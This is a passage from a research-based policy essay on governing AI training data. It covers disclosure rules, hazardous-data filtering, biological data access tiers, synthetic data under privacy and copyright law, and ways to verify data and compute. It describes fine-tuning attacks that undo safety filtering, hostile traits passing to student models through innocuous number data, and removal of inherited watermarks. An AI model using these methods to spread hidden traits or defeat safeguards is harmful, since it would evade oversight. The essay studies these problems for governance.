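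Stricter enforcement could make providers publish the missing summaries and rewrite the vague entries. It would not help the novelist, because the AI Office checks only whether a provider has filled in the template properly. The Commission's notice rules out checking whether a provider trained on a particular work.

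## Restricting access to data as a way to limit what models can do

Disclosure rules apply after a developer has chosen its data. Some researchers want regulators to step in earlier and monitor or withhold the data developers need, as governments already do with advanced chips. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that this would be more durable than rules based on model size, because the largest models are not necessarily the riskiest. According to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), even a fairly small model can match a larger one if its training data is specific enough.

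Data is much harder to control than chips. Few companies make the best chips, and two developers cannot use the same chip at full capacity at the same time. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, point out that any number of developers can use the same data, that copying it costs almost nothing, and that models can increasingly generate more of it. They still see ways to intervene. Data owners could plant unique strings in their text to detect unauthorised use, and developers could filter out harmful material. Developers and data vendors could report their datasets and guard against theft of both the datasets and the methods for generating them. Vendors could also check who their customers are.

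Synthetic data weakens some of these measures. A model that rewrites a text will usually drop the planted string, and no vendor checks the identity of a developer that generates its own data. Thakur and Hausenloy warn in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data* that synthetic data could undermine both compute and data governance.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes two ways regulators can use data. They can use the amount or type of data to decide which models to examine, or they can limit who has access to the data.

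### Data as a legal trigger

The EU AI Act has a weak version of the first approach. Annex XIII lists a dataset criterion for designation but sets no figure for it.

It would be hard to choose a threshold for the number of training tokens. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens each, so both would fall on the same side of the threshold, although the larger one took about 50 times as much compute. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model on R1's output, which added only about 0.02% to the model's token count, so the threshold would also fail to separate that model from the original.

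President Biden's executive order, since revoked, instead based its reporting threshold partly on the type of data. It was 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, which is above the biological threshold but below the general one. The state laws that followed the order cover only broadly capable models, so they have no equivalent for specialised biological ones.

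Whether a trigger of this kind applies depends on how the law describes the data. The order did not specify whether model-generated sequences counted as biological sequence data, or how to measure "primarily" for a model trained on both sequences and ordinary text. Adding enough generated text to a biological dataset could push the biological share below half without removing any sequences. A threshold based on the absolute amount of biological data would avoid this problem, but a regulator would still have to decide whether generated sequences count.

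### Whether human text is still scarce

Limiting access to ordinary human text would constrain developers only if they needed it. Caputo cites an estimate that the world's stock of text is around 300 trillion tokens, compared with about 15 trillion used to train leading models at the time. Hausenloy and colleagues cite a forecast that developers will exhaust public human text between 2026 and 2032.

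A model can reach the American compute threshold by training on a small fraction of the stock. Researchers once found that about 20 training tokens per parameter made the best use of a compute budget. At that ratio, 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a model with 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the estimated stock. But developers often train smaller models on more tokens than this, and much of the stock is low-quality, so good text can run short much sooner than the 6% figure suggests.

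The best-known reason to doubt that synthetic data can replace restricted data is model collapse, a gradual loss of quality when models are trained on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used its output to train the next model, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

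Rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain fact, and each model writes 1,000 documents to train the next. Even if the model mentions the fact at the right rate, the chance that none of the documents includes it is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Once the fact is missing from the training text, later models cannot recover it.

The result depended on replacing the human text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original text in every generation, the damage was minor. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared training on only the newest dataset with training on all the data accumulated so far. In a simple linear model, error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each new dataset replaces the last. If the data accumulates, the i-th dataset makes up only 1/i of the total and adds error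 in proportion to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.64 times its initial level. They found a similar difference in small language models.

Accumulation is closer to how developers work and to what happens on the web, where generated pages join human ones. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of web and synthetic text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same prediction accuracy 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. They found no deterioration from rewritten text, but mixtures with textbook-style text generated from scratch showed some of the patterns expected from model collapse. Their experiments covered one round of generation,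 so they do not show what happens after many.

Reinforcement learning also differs from the closed loop that Shumailov and colleagues studied. When a model writes code and a test rejects the code that fails, the test adds information that the model did not have. This helps explain how developers have improved models' reasoning so much with data that models largely wrote.

Model collapse is therefore a risk for developers who train carelessly, and it gives regulators little control over other developers. Caputo notes that companies can use compute to generate training data, so those with the most chips keep their advantage. He thinks data is unlikely to be the main obstacle to progress, but that some abilities could still require particular sources. Phi-4's weak factual recall supports the second point, since a model cannot reason its way to a fact it has never seen.

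### Removing hazardous text before training

Several developers filter hazardous text out of their training data, but few publish enough detail to judge the results. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) is the most thorough public test on language models. In it, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They tested whether leaving dangerous biology out of the training text would keep a model from learning it.

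Their software searched every document for terms on a blocklist and flagged those that contained at least two. The stronger filter removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In the weaker version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage and kept those it classified as harmless, which reduced the share removed from that stage to 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

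O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge without containing it. On the harder version of the test, where the models could not compare possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general ability.

The filtering also withstood attempts to undo it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained far behind the unfiltered one, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer can usually undo safeguards added after training. But by the usual formula, each attack used only about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/1,800 of the compute used to pretrain the model, and took 17 hours on two chips. The experiment shows that an attack with this little compute fails, but it provides little evidence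 about attacks that use more.

The filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a search tool could supply much of what the filter had removed. Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues note that other groups who filtered out toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to manipulate. They suggest that a model can learn to behave badly from many sources, but can learn a precise scientific fact only from the few documents that contain it.

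The results for specialised models are less encouraging. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that filtering protein models worked and mainly affected the intended abilities, but its effects did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. These models are usually small and cheap to modify, and developers typically let anyone download their parameters. The protection may therefore be weakest for the models that depend most on biological data.

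### Tiered access to biological data

A developer can filter its own dataset, but keeping others from using the material requires controlling the data at its source. More than 100 researchers endorsed such controls at a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of control, from 0 to 4, based on how much a type of data is likely to help an AI model gain dangerous abilities. Level 0, which covers the vast majority of biological data, has no restrictions. The proposal applies only to newly created data, because nobody can recall what is already public.

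At the higher levels, approved researchers would run their code on the data inside secure computing environments and could take out only results that had been checked. If they trained a model on the most hazardous data, they could not take out its parameters. Health researchers already use such environments for patient records, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the environments have little track record with large AI training runs.

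*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, makes a similar case for narrow restrictions that governments regularly reassess. In *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Jassi Pannu, who worked on the proposal, the share of data that would be restricted is estimated at 1%.

Even a narrow restriction can do harm. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the most obvious worry, that scientists may urgently need restricted data during an outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. That answers much of the objection if officials act quickly, but they may find this hard because they know least in the first days of an outbreak.

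Sorting datasets one at a time can also miss risks. EBRC (2026), an American research consortium for engineering biology, warns that combining individually harmless records can reveal dangerous characteristics that no single collection contains. It recommends managed access to federal biological data partly for this reason.

These remain proposals, and the evidence for the levels is thin. Bloomfield and colleagues call their examples preliminary. They cite tests in which developers left out certain virus data and the resulting models did worse on related tasks. These results support the general idea that restricting data can limit what models can do, but they do not establish which types of data belong at which level.

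### Whether generated data could replace what was withheld

O'Brien and colleagues expect that obtaining good training text, rather than enough compute, may become the main obstacle to undoing a filter. The dataset they used for their attacks contains 24,453 documents, and its creators spent over $200,000 on it and related datasets and tests. Synthetic data could lower that cost, because a model that already has the knowledge could write the text.

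A teacher model can only generate what it has learned or can infer. If every developer left out the same material, students would have no teacher to learn it from directly. But one strong model trained on unfiltered data could supply that material to many others. Its owner can refuse and record suspicious requests if the model is closed, but not if people can download its parameters. The value of withholding data from one model therefore depends partly on the safeguards of every other capable model. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes access tiers for the tools themselves.

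It is uncertain how well generated text would restore filtered knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tried to suppress dangerous knowledge further by using Claude to rewrite their documents with false information and then training models on the result. The filtered models' test scores often rose instead. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to exploit cues in the test questions. A higher score after training on generated text is therefore weak evidence that real knowledge has returned.

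Generated data is probably a poorer substitute for laboratory measurements than for text. A model's prediction of an experimental result depends on earlier experiments and repeats their errors, which a new experiment can reveal. Bloomfield and colleagues base their levels on the related assumption that living things are too complex for a model to predict the most dangerous properties from basic data alone. They acknowledge that some models already make useful predictions from basic data, and that the levels would need revision if models became good enough at this. Their lowest restricted level includes some data predicted by models rather than measured in experiments.

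Access limits are therefore most likely to work for new, expensive measurements that few institutions hold. At most, they can make it harder to acquire knowledge that is already in textbooks and public models.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filters and access rules depend on someone being able to tell, by looking at a dataset, what it would teach a model. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case where this fails. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

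The effect extended beyond harmless preferences. When the teacher was a model that earlier training had made hostile to people, students trained on numbers it generated sometimes gave hostile answers too. In these experiments, the transfer worked when teacher and student came from the same base model and mostly failed otherwise.

Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason for this. Suppose that a small change d to the base model's parameters gives the teacher its trait. Let the matrix J describe how much each output changes with each parameter, for whatever prompts appear in the training data. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about Jd. A student that starts from the same base and takes one small training step to match those outputs (with squared error as the loss) moves in the direction JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between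 this movement and the teacher's change is

d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

so the step can never take the student away from the teacher, whatever the data is about. The proof covers only one small step, and it does not guarantee that the trait will appear. It also requires both models to start from the same parameters, since otherwise J would differ between them.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original parameters and training a small add-on. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and usually weakened or vanished when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those used in training.

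Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that the amount of data and the training settings explain much of the variation in how strongly a student model picks up a teacher model's preference. They trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student that trained only the smallest add-on set of parameters named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that trained all its parameters. With far more sequences, training all the parameters also transferred the preference. Small add-ons and large datasets are both common in practice, so the effect matters outside the laboratory, though its strength varies enormously.

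A shared base model matters a great deal but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small student models on numbers generated by teacher models with a favourite animal. They compared each student with control students whose teacher had no such preference. The table shows the share of students that chose the animal more often than every control, and how much more likely those students were to choose it than their matched controls.

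| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

When Tang and colleagues had students learn from the teacher's probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. Here the student writes the text and the teacher only scores each possible next token, so the text can be entirely harmless while the scores carry the teacher's influence. Most of these experiments used very small models and preferences for animals, so they provide little evidence about how often harmful traits pass between commercial models.

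Better inspection may catch some transfers. Feng and colleagues describe a variant in which a teacher model's ordinary written answers passed its preference to student models from other families, even after a filter had removed references to the subject. When people and AI judges studied the text more closely, they could often find subtle traces of the preference. Nobody has shown that random numbers can carry detailed scientific knowledge, so subliminal learning is not an obvious way around the biological controls. It transfers behavioural tendencies, which filtering seems least able to remove.

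For a regulator, a clean dataset is therefore weak evidence that a student model has not picked up its teacher's faults. A regulator who knew which model produced the data would at least know where to look for faults and whether the two models share a base. Even a full record would not show how much the student had picked up, because Tang and colleagues found that teachers with equally strong preferences could pass on very different amounts, depending on how their own training documents had expressed the preference. The risk from generated numbers or text is greatest when a company trains a new model on the output of an earlier version built from the same base.

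## Copyright and privacy rules when the data is generated

Copyright and privacy law depend on tracing data to its source. A patient can withdraw consent only for records that someone can link to that patient, and a company can delete a person's data only if it can find that data. A newspaper can refuse to let AI developers use its articles, but the refusal doesn't cover everything others write about the same events.

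Generating data can break this connection. Suppose a hospital trains a model on 10,000 patient records and uses it to generate 10,000 new ones, including one for a 54-year-old woman with diabetes and high blood pressure. That record is based on many real patients but describes none of them, so nobody can ask the hospital to remove it. Or suppose a newspaper reports that a town closed a bridge after inspectors found cracks in two supports, and a language model turns the report into a reading exercise. Copyright protects the newspaper's wording but not the facts, and the exercise keeps only the facts.

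Synthetic data remains connected to the original data if the model copies too closely. If a hospital has only one 97-year-old patient with a certain rare blood disorder, a synthetic record with the same age and disorder may identify that patient. If a language model has memorised a newspaper report, an exercise it generates may repeat whole paragraphs of the report. Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2025), in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, note that the problem is most likely with rare combinations of attributes, so synthetic data gives the least protection to minorities and other people with unusual attributes. They also cite a study in which four location points were enough to identify 95% of 1.5 million mobile phone users.

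### When synthetic data is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It does not cover anonymous data and has no separate category for synthetic data. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) points out that producing synthetic records from real ones counts as processing personal data. A hospital that generates synthetic patient records this way therefore needs a legal basis for doing so, even if the new records turn out to be anonymous.

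According to *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), some legal experts think synthetic data can be personal or anonymous depending on how easily someone could identify a person from it, while others would always treat it as anonymous. The paper argues that both groups pay too little attention to attacks that recover information about real people.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, supports a case-by-case approach. Its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) propose three tests for whether data is anonymous: nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other information about that person, or use it to infer something about them. Data that passes all three is anonymous, and data that fails any of them needs closer analysis. The risk of identification must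 be insignificant in practice, but it need not be zero. The EDPB invited comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

Under the draft, the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. The hospital could compare the synthetic records with its originals and recognise the 97-year-old, while an AI developer that bought them might not be able to. But if the developer is reasonably likely to pass the records to someone who can identify the patient, the records become personal data for the developer too. A contract that forbids re-identification helps less than a law that does, because the parties can change or ignore a contract.

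A model can also contain personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if people are very unlikely to obtain that data, either by extracting it from the model or by asking the model questions. Regulators should thoroughly check any claim of anonymity. Inaccurate information can also be personal data, such as a model's wrong guess about a real person. A training exercise that includes a named person's address therefore contains personal data, even if a teacher model wrote it.

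Regulators also recommend synthetic data for protecting privacy. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another draft, advise developers to consider synthetic data before collecting personal data, and to replace real data with it afterwards where feasible. In its guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies, the British privacy regulator takes much the same view as the EDPB, that the status of synthetic data depends on whether someone can infer the original personal data from it. Singapore's proposed guide of July 2024 also treats synthetic data mainly as a privacy technology, according to Kapania and colleagues. This advice suits a hospital that wants to share records safely, but it gives much less guidance to a developer whose teacher model learned from billions of web pages.

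### Getting around consent

Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, argue that synthetic data lets companies avoid asking for consent. Their main concern is enforcement by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects privacy without a general federal privacy law. Most of the FTC's cases against companies that trained models on personal data have alleged deception, often because a company collected or used the data without proper consent. If a company trains on artificial faces instead, the FTC may be unable to show that any customer was deceived.

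Whitney and Norman give the example of Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system wrongly flagged customers as likely criminals. The FTC acted because the system's use was unfair. They note that Rite Aid had also trained the system on shop camera footage without consent, so the FTC could have acted before the system harmed anyone. If Rite Aid had trained it on synthetic faces, the FTC would have had to rely on unfairness alone, which usually means waiting for harm.

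Artificial faces still come from real people. Microsoft built its FaceSynthetics collection of 100,000 faces from scans of 511 people. If one of them withdrew consent, Microsoft could delete that person's scan but would also have to decide which artificial faces to remove. If each face came from a single scan, it would remove about 200. If the software blended features from many scans, it could remove nearly all of them or none.

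The argument is strongest where records are poor. A company that deceives people when it collects their photographs has broken the law at that point. Generating new images later doesn't undo this, but it affects the FTC's ability to trace the photographs into later models. The argument applies less directly in Europe, where companies that scrape the web for AI training often rely on "legitimate interest" instead of consent, which requires them to weigh their own interests against those of the people affected. Those people can object or ask for deletion, but they too need to know who has their data.

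### Whether a student inherits liability for copyright

According to Criminal Law Library Blog's *Better than the Real Thing*, law professor Peter Lee expects synthetic datasets to avoid many copyright claims. Whether a dataset avoids them depends on what material was copied and who copied it.

EU law allows developers to copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the owner has reserved that right. Website owners usually reserve it with an instruction that crawlers can read. If a developer rewrites a newspaper article as an exercise, as Microsoft did with web pages for phi-4, its software has to copy the article first, so the newspaper's reservation applies to that copying. If another company did the rewriting and posted the exercise online, the developer's crawler would find a page with no reservation. The newspaper could still have a claim against the company that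 copied the article, but would have to find it first.

In the United States, the teacher model's training may have been lawful, in which case the student model would have no infringement to inherit. In June 2025, two federal judges in California considered whether training on copyrighted books was fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but did not extend this to building a permanent library of pirated ones. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the evidence before him, but warned that such training would often be illegal because a model's output could flood the market for the originals.

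Even if the teacher's training was unlawful, the student's developer is not automatically liable. The developer infringes copyright if it copies protected expression itself. The newspaper would therefore have a claim if the dataset of exercises contained memorised paragraphs, but not if it contained only facts from the newspaper. Under American law the developer would be liable even if it did not know where the paragraphs came from, though a court could reduce the damages.

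In the closest American case, people wrote the training text instead of a teacher model. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a legal search tool, and Thomson Reuters refused to license the case summaries in its Westlaw database. Ross then bought about 25,000 memos from a contractor whose lawyers had used the summaries to write legal questions and had been told not to copy them word for word. In February 2025, a federal judge found that the questions had still copied 2,243 summaries too closely. The courts also rejected Ross's fair use defence. Buying rewritten text from a supplier is therefore no defence in itself. But Ross was building a direct competitor to Westlaw, and its tool was not generative AI, so the case is weaker evidence about a general chatbot trained on looser paraphrases.

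A student model's parameters could also infringe copyright. The US Copyright Office argued in its May 2025 report on AI training that parameters can be a copy of a work if the model has memorised enough of the work's protected expression. In November 2025, a Munich court applied similar reasoning to OpenAI's models, which had memorised German song lyrics. That month, the High Court in London ruled that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures it had learned from. Both were first-instance rulings. On the Munich court's reasoning, a student that memorised lyrics from its teacher's output would also contain a copy of them.

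None of these cases involved a model trained on another model's text, and how far liability reaches through such text remains unsettled.

The teacher model's owner has a weak copyright claim to the model's output. American law requires a human author, so text that a model wrote without creative human input probably has no copyright, although a person's selection and arrangement of it may be protected. This is one reason AI companies rely on their terms of service when they accuse rivals of unauthorised distillation.

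### Ordering a company to delete a model

In several settlements, the FTC has required companies to delete both improperly obtained data and the models they trained on it. Whitney and Norman's examples include the photo app Everalbum and the WeightWatchers service Kurbo. Model deletion is meant to stop a company from profiting from its misconduct, and it can cost far more than a fine.

A deletion order could plausibly cover a student model, which is trained on another model's output. The FTC ordered Everalbum to delete any model it had developed wholly or partly with its users' facial data. If Everalbum had trained a student on such a model's output, the FTC could have argued that the student was also developed partly with that data. Everalbum could have answered that the student never processed a user's face. The FTC could avoid this dispute by stating in its orders that they also cover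 models trained on a deleted model's output.

A settlement is much harder to apply to a student that belongs to another company, because it binds only the company that agrees to it. Rite Aid had to tell third parties to delete the photographs it had shared and any algorithms developed from them. A similar instruction could cover customers who had bought a teacher's output, but the seller would have to know who they were. The instruction would achieve little if a customer had already released a student for anyone to download.

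European authorities can also order deletion, but on a different basis. According to the EDPB, they can require a developer that processed personal data unlawfully to erase part of the dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself. The order must be proportionate, and authorities may consider whether the developer could fix the violation another way, such as by retraining the model. Another company that uses a model still containing personal data should first check where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its later use, and the original violation should not make that use unlawful.

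The opinion applies these principles to later use of the same model, but they also suggest how to treat student models. A student that learned someone's address from its teacher would contain personal data, and an authority could act against it. If the student learned only how to solve equations, it would not contain personal data, even if its teacher's training had broken the law. The European remedy therefore depends on whether the model contains personal data, while the American one depends on the benefit the company gained.

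Copyright law is closer to the European approach. An American court can order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles that can reproduce them. A student model that can reproduce a protected book might count as such an article, but one that learned only general writing skill from its teacher probably would not. A developer that might lose its teacher model could therefore keep much of the teacher's ability in a student that contains no traceable personal data or protected text.

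### Whether the law needs rethinking

Gal and Lynskey (2023), in *Synthetic Data*, argue that synthetic data upsets the balance existing laws strike between privacy, security and the usefulness of data, and that the laws need reform. For example, making a dataset harder to connect to real people protects them from identification, but it can also take the dataset outside the privacy law that gave them rights over it.

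Cofone and colleagues agree with most of this, but argue that the risks depend on the kind of synthetic data and on the assumptions behind it. They distinguish three kinds:

- Transformed data is collected data that someone has altered, for example by slightly changing patients' ages. It carries the greatest risk of re-identification.
- Augmented data adds invented cases to collected ones, such as extra CVs from women in a set that contains few. It is usually safer for individuals, but an invented person can closely resemble one of the few real ones.
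- Simulated data comes almost entirely from background knowledge, such as the rules of Go. It rarely exposes anyone's records, but it can be badly wrong if the assumptions are.

They also think privacy law focuses too much on whether people can be identified. A shop could train a model entirely on synthetic customer data, then use it to guess from a real customer's purchases that she is pregnant. The synthetic training data doesn't protect her, and if it reflects stereotypes, the guess may be wrong as well as intrusive.

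The practical disagreement is about what to regulate. Gal and Lynskey think synthetic data strengthens the case for rules on how companies use data. Cofone and colleagues are not convinced that such rules should replace rules on where data comes from, as long as the rules on origin also cover how the data was generated and what assumptions were made.

Rules on how a model is used are enough to protect the pregnant customer, since a ban on guessing whether someone is pregnant would apply whatever data the model learned from. Such rules would not help the newspaper, whose claim depends on whether someone copied its article, or a patient who wants a record deleted.

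Generated text also fits the three categories less neatly than patient records do. An exercise that GPT-4o writes from a short prompt resembles simulated data in that no particular document went into it, but GPT-4o learned from other people's writing and may have memorised some of it. The low risk that Cofone and colleagues see in simulated data therefore doesn't automatically extend to such exercises, and anyone examining the assumptions behind them needs to know what GPT-4o was trained on.

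## Checking what data and compute a developer used

Most of the rules described so far depend on what a developer reports about its own work. A regulator can check a report about data by looking for signs of a teacher model in the dataset or the finished model. It can check a report about compute by comparing the developer's figures with one another and with other companies' records.

### Recognising generated text

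A text classifier is a model trained to tell AI-written text from human writing. It needs only the text, so a regulator could run one on a sample of a developer's dataset. Early classifiers were inaccurate. OpenAI's classifier of January 2023 caught 26% of AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones, and the company withdrew it within six months. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of essays by non-native speakers. The best detectors have since improved. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that the commercial detector Pangram could catch nearly all longer AI-written passages while wrongly flagging only 0.5% of human ones.

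A regulator usually wants to know what share of a dataset is synthetic, and even a weak classifier can help with that. If the classifier catches a share t of synthetic documents, wrongly flags a share e of human ones, and flags a share f of the whole dataset, then

synthetic share = (f − e) / (t − e)

If a classifier with the error rates of OpenAI's old one flagged 12.4% of a dataset's documents, 20% of the dataset would be synthetic. But if it caught 60% of this teacher model's text instead of 26%, the same result would mean only 7% was synthetic. Researchers mostly test detectors on essays, reviews and articles, so catch rates for code or worked mathematics could be quite different.

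A classifier can sometimes identify the teacher as well. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained one to pick which of five chatbots had written an answer. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and it kept much of that accuracy when another model reworded or translated the text. A real investigation would be harder, because the teacher might not be among the candidates.

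No classifier can identify who had a text generated, which matters for the EU's training summary. A page that a stranger generated with a chatbot and posted online looks the same as one generated for the provider.

### Finding the teacher in the finished model

A watermark makes a teacher's text recognisable to anyone who holds a secret key. In a common design, the key splits the vocabulary into two halves before each token, and the teacher slightly favours the "green" half. A student that trains on enough of this text picks up the same preference. A tester can have the student write T tokens and count the green ones, G. An unaffected model would average half, so the excess in standard deviations is

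z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

If 5,250 of 10,000 tokens are green, z is 5, which would happen by chance about once in 3.5 million tests.

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues fine-tuned a student model on text that included watermarked output from a teacher model. They detected the watermark in the student with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, even when only 5% of the training text carried it. The tester needs the teacher's watermark key, and the test works best with access to the student's parameters. Pan, Liu and colleagues found in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) that a developer could remove the inherited watermark without losing much of what the student had learned. The test can therefore give strong evidence that a model was trained on a particular teacher's output, but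 little evidence that it wasn't.

Other tests check whether two models are related and don't need a watermark. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compare two models' parameters to see whether both started from the same random values. They tested all 210 pairs among 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair. Such a test would help with the EU's compute count, which includes the original model's training when a developer builds on its parameters. It can't detect a student model that started from fresh parameters and learned only from a teacher model's text.

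*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether one model was derived from another, using the probabilities the suspect model assigns to text, without access to its parameters. Models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. If the suspect's probabilities track the order of the original model's training data, the suspect almost certainly descends from the original. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned models, the chance of a match that strong arising by coincidence was around 1 in 100 million or less in all but six cases. The tester needs the original's training data and its order, which few companies would hand over.

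The evidence is weakest for student models that learned only from unmarked text. In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa and colleagues tried to pick a student's teacher from a list of candidates. Overlap in wording was an unreliable clue, but students did copy their teachers' grammatical patterns. Matching those patterns is a reasonable way to choose whom to question, but it is far less certain than a sanction would require. The assessment of detection methods that H.R. 8283 calls for would be most useful for these cases.

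### Signed records of origin

A developer can also record which teacher model generated the data at the time it is generated. The developer's software computes a short fingerprint of each file, adds the teacher's name, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that nobody has altered the file or the record since. C2PA, an industry standard, is used to sign photographs and video in this way. Plain text loses its record when someone copies it into another file, so the record has to stay with the dataset.

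A valid signature shows who made a statement, but the statement can still be wrong. Ordinary dataset records are often wrong. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre et al., 2023) audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites left out the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check that a model was trained on the declared data. The developer commits in advance to its data and random choices, and saves copies of the model during training. An inspector then reruns a few segments of the training and checks that the results match the saved copies. The inspector needs the data, the saved copies and some chips, so this check is much more intrusive than the others. It would verify both the data and the compute used in the training run,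 but it wouldn't reveal who wrote the data.

### Checking a compute total

Compute is easier to check than data because it leaves physical evidence. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that compute can be measured and that only a few companies have much of it. Erben and colleagues describe several ways a regulator could use these facts.

The simplest check is to compare the hardware-based and parameter-based estimates of training compute. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. The regulator could make a third estimate from electricity use. At 40% utilisation and roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip with cooling, 10^25 FLOP on H100s takes about 10 gigawatt-hours. A provider that reported using that much electricity but only 10^24 FLOP would need to explain the difference.

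This comparison can catch mistakes and careless under-reporting, but not a consistent set of false figures, because the provider supplies all the figures. It is also a weak check on synthetic data. If the developer of the hypothetical 30-billion-parameter student left data generation out of both estimates, both would be 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the hardware estimate included generation and the parameter estimate didn't, they would differ by a factor of 6.6, still under the tenfold limit.

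Cloud companies could supply independent figures, because their billing records already show how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how the chips are connected. Tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks suggest a large training run. But these records give only an upper limit on the run's size, because the customer may use some of the chips for other work. They are also less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as with Google. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so Erben and colleagues suggest that the EU could start by inviting providers to submit cloud records voluntarily.

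A regulator also has to find developers that report nothing. Cloud companies could check the identity of large customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required American cloud companies to do this for foreign customers training powerful models. It also required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a training run on a cluster that size would reach the EU threshold in three days. A cluster a tenth as large would take a month, so a European register of clusters would need a much lower cut-off.

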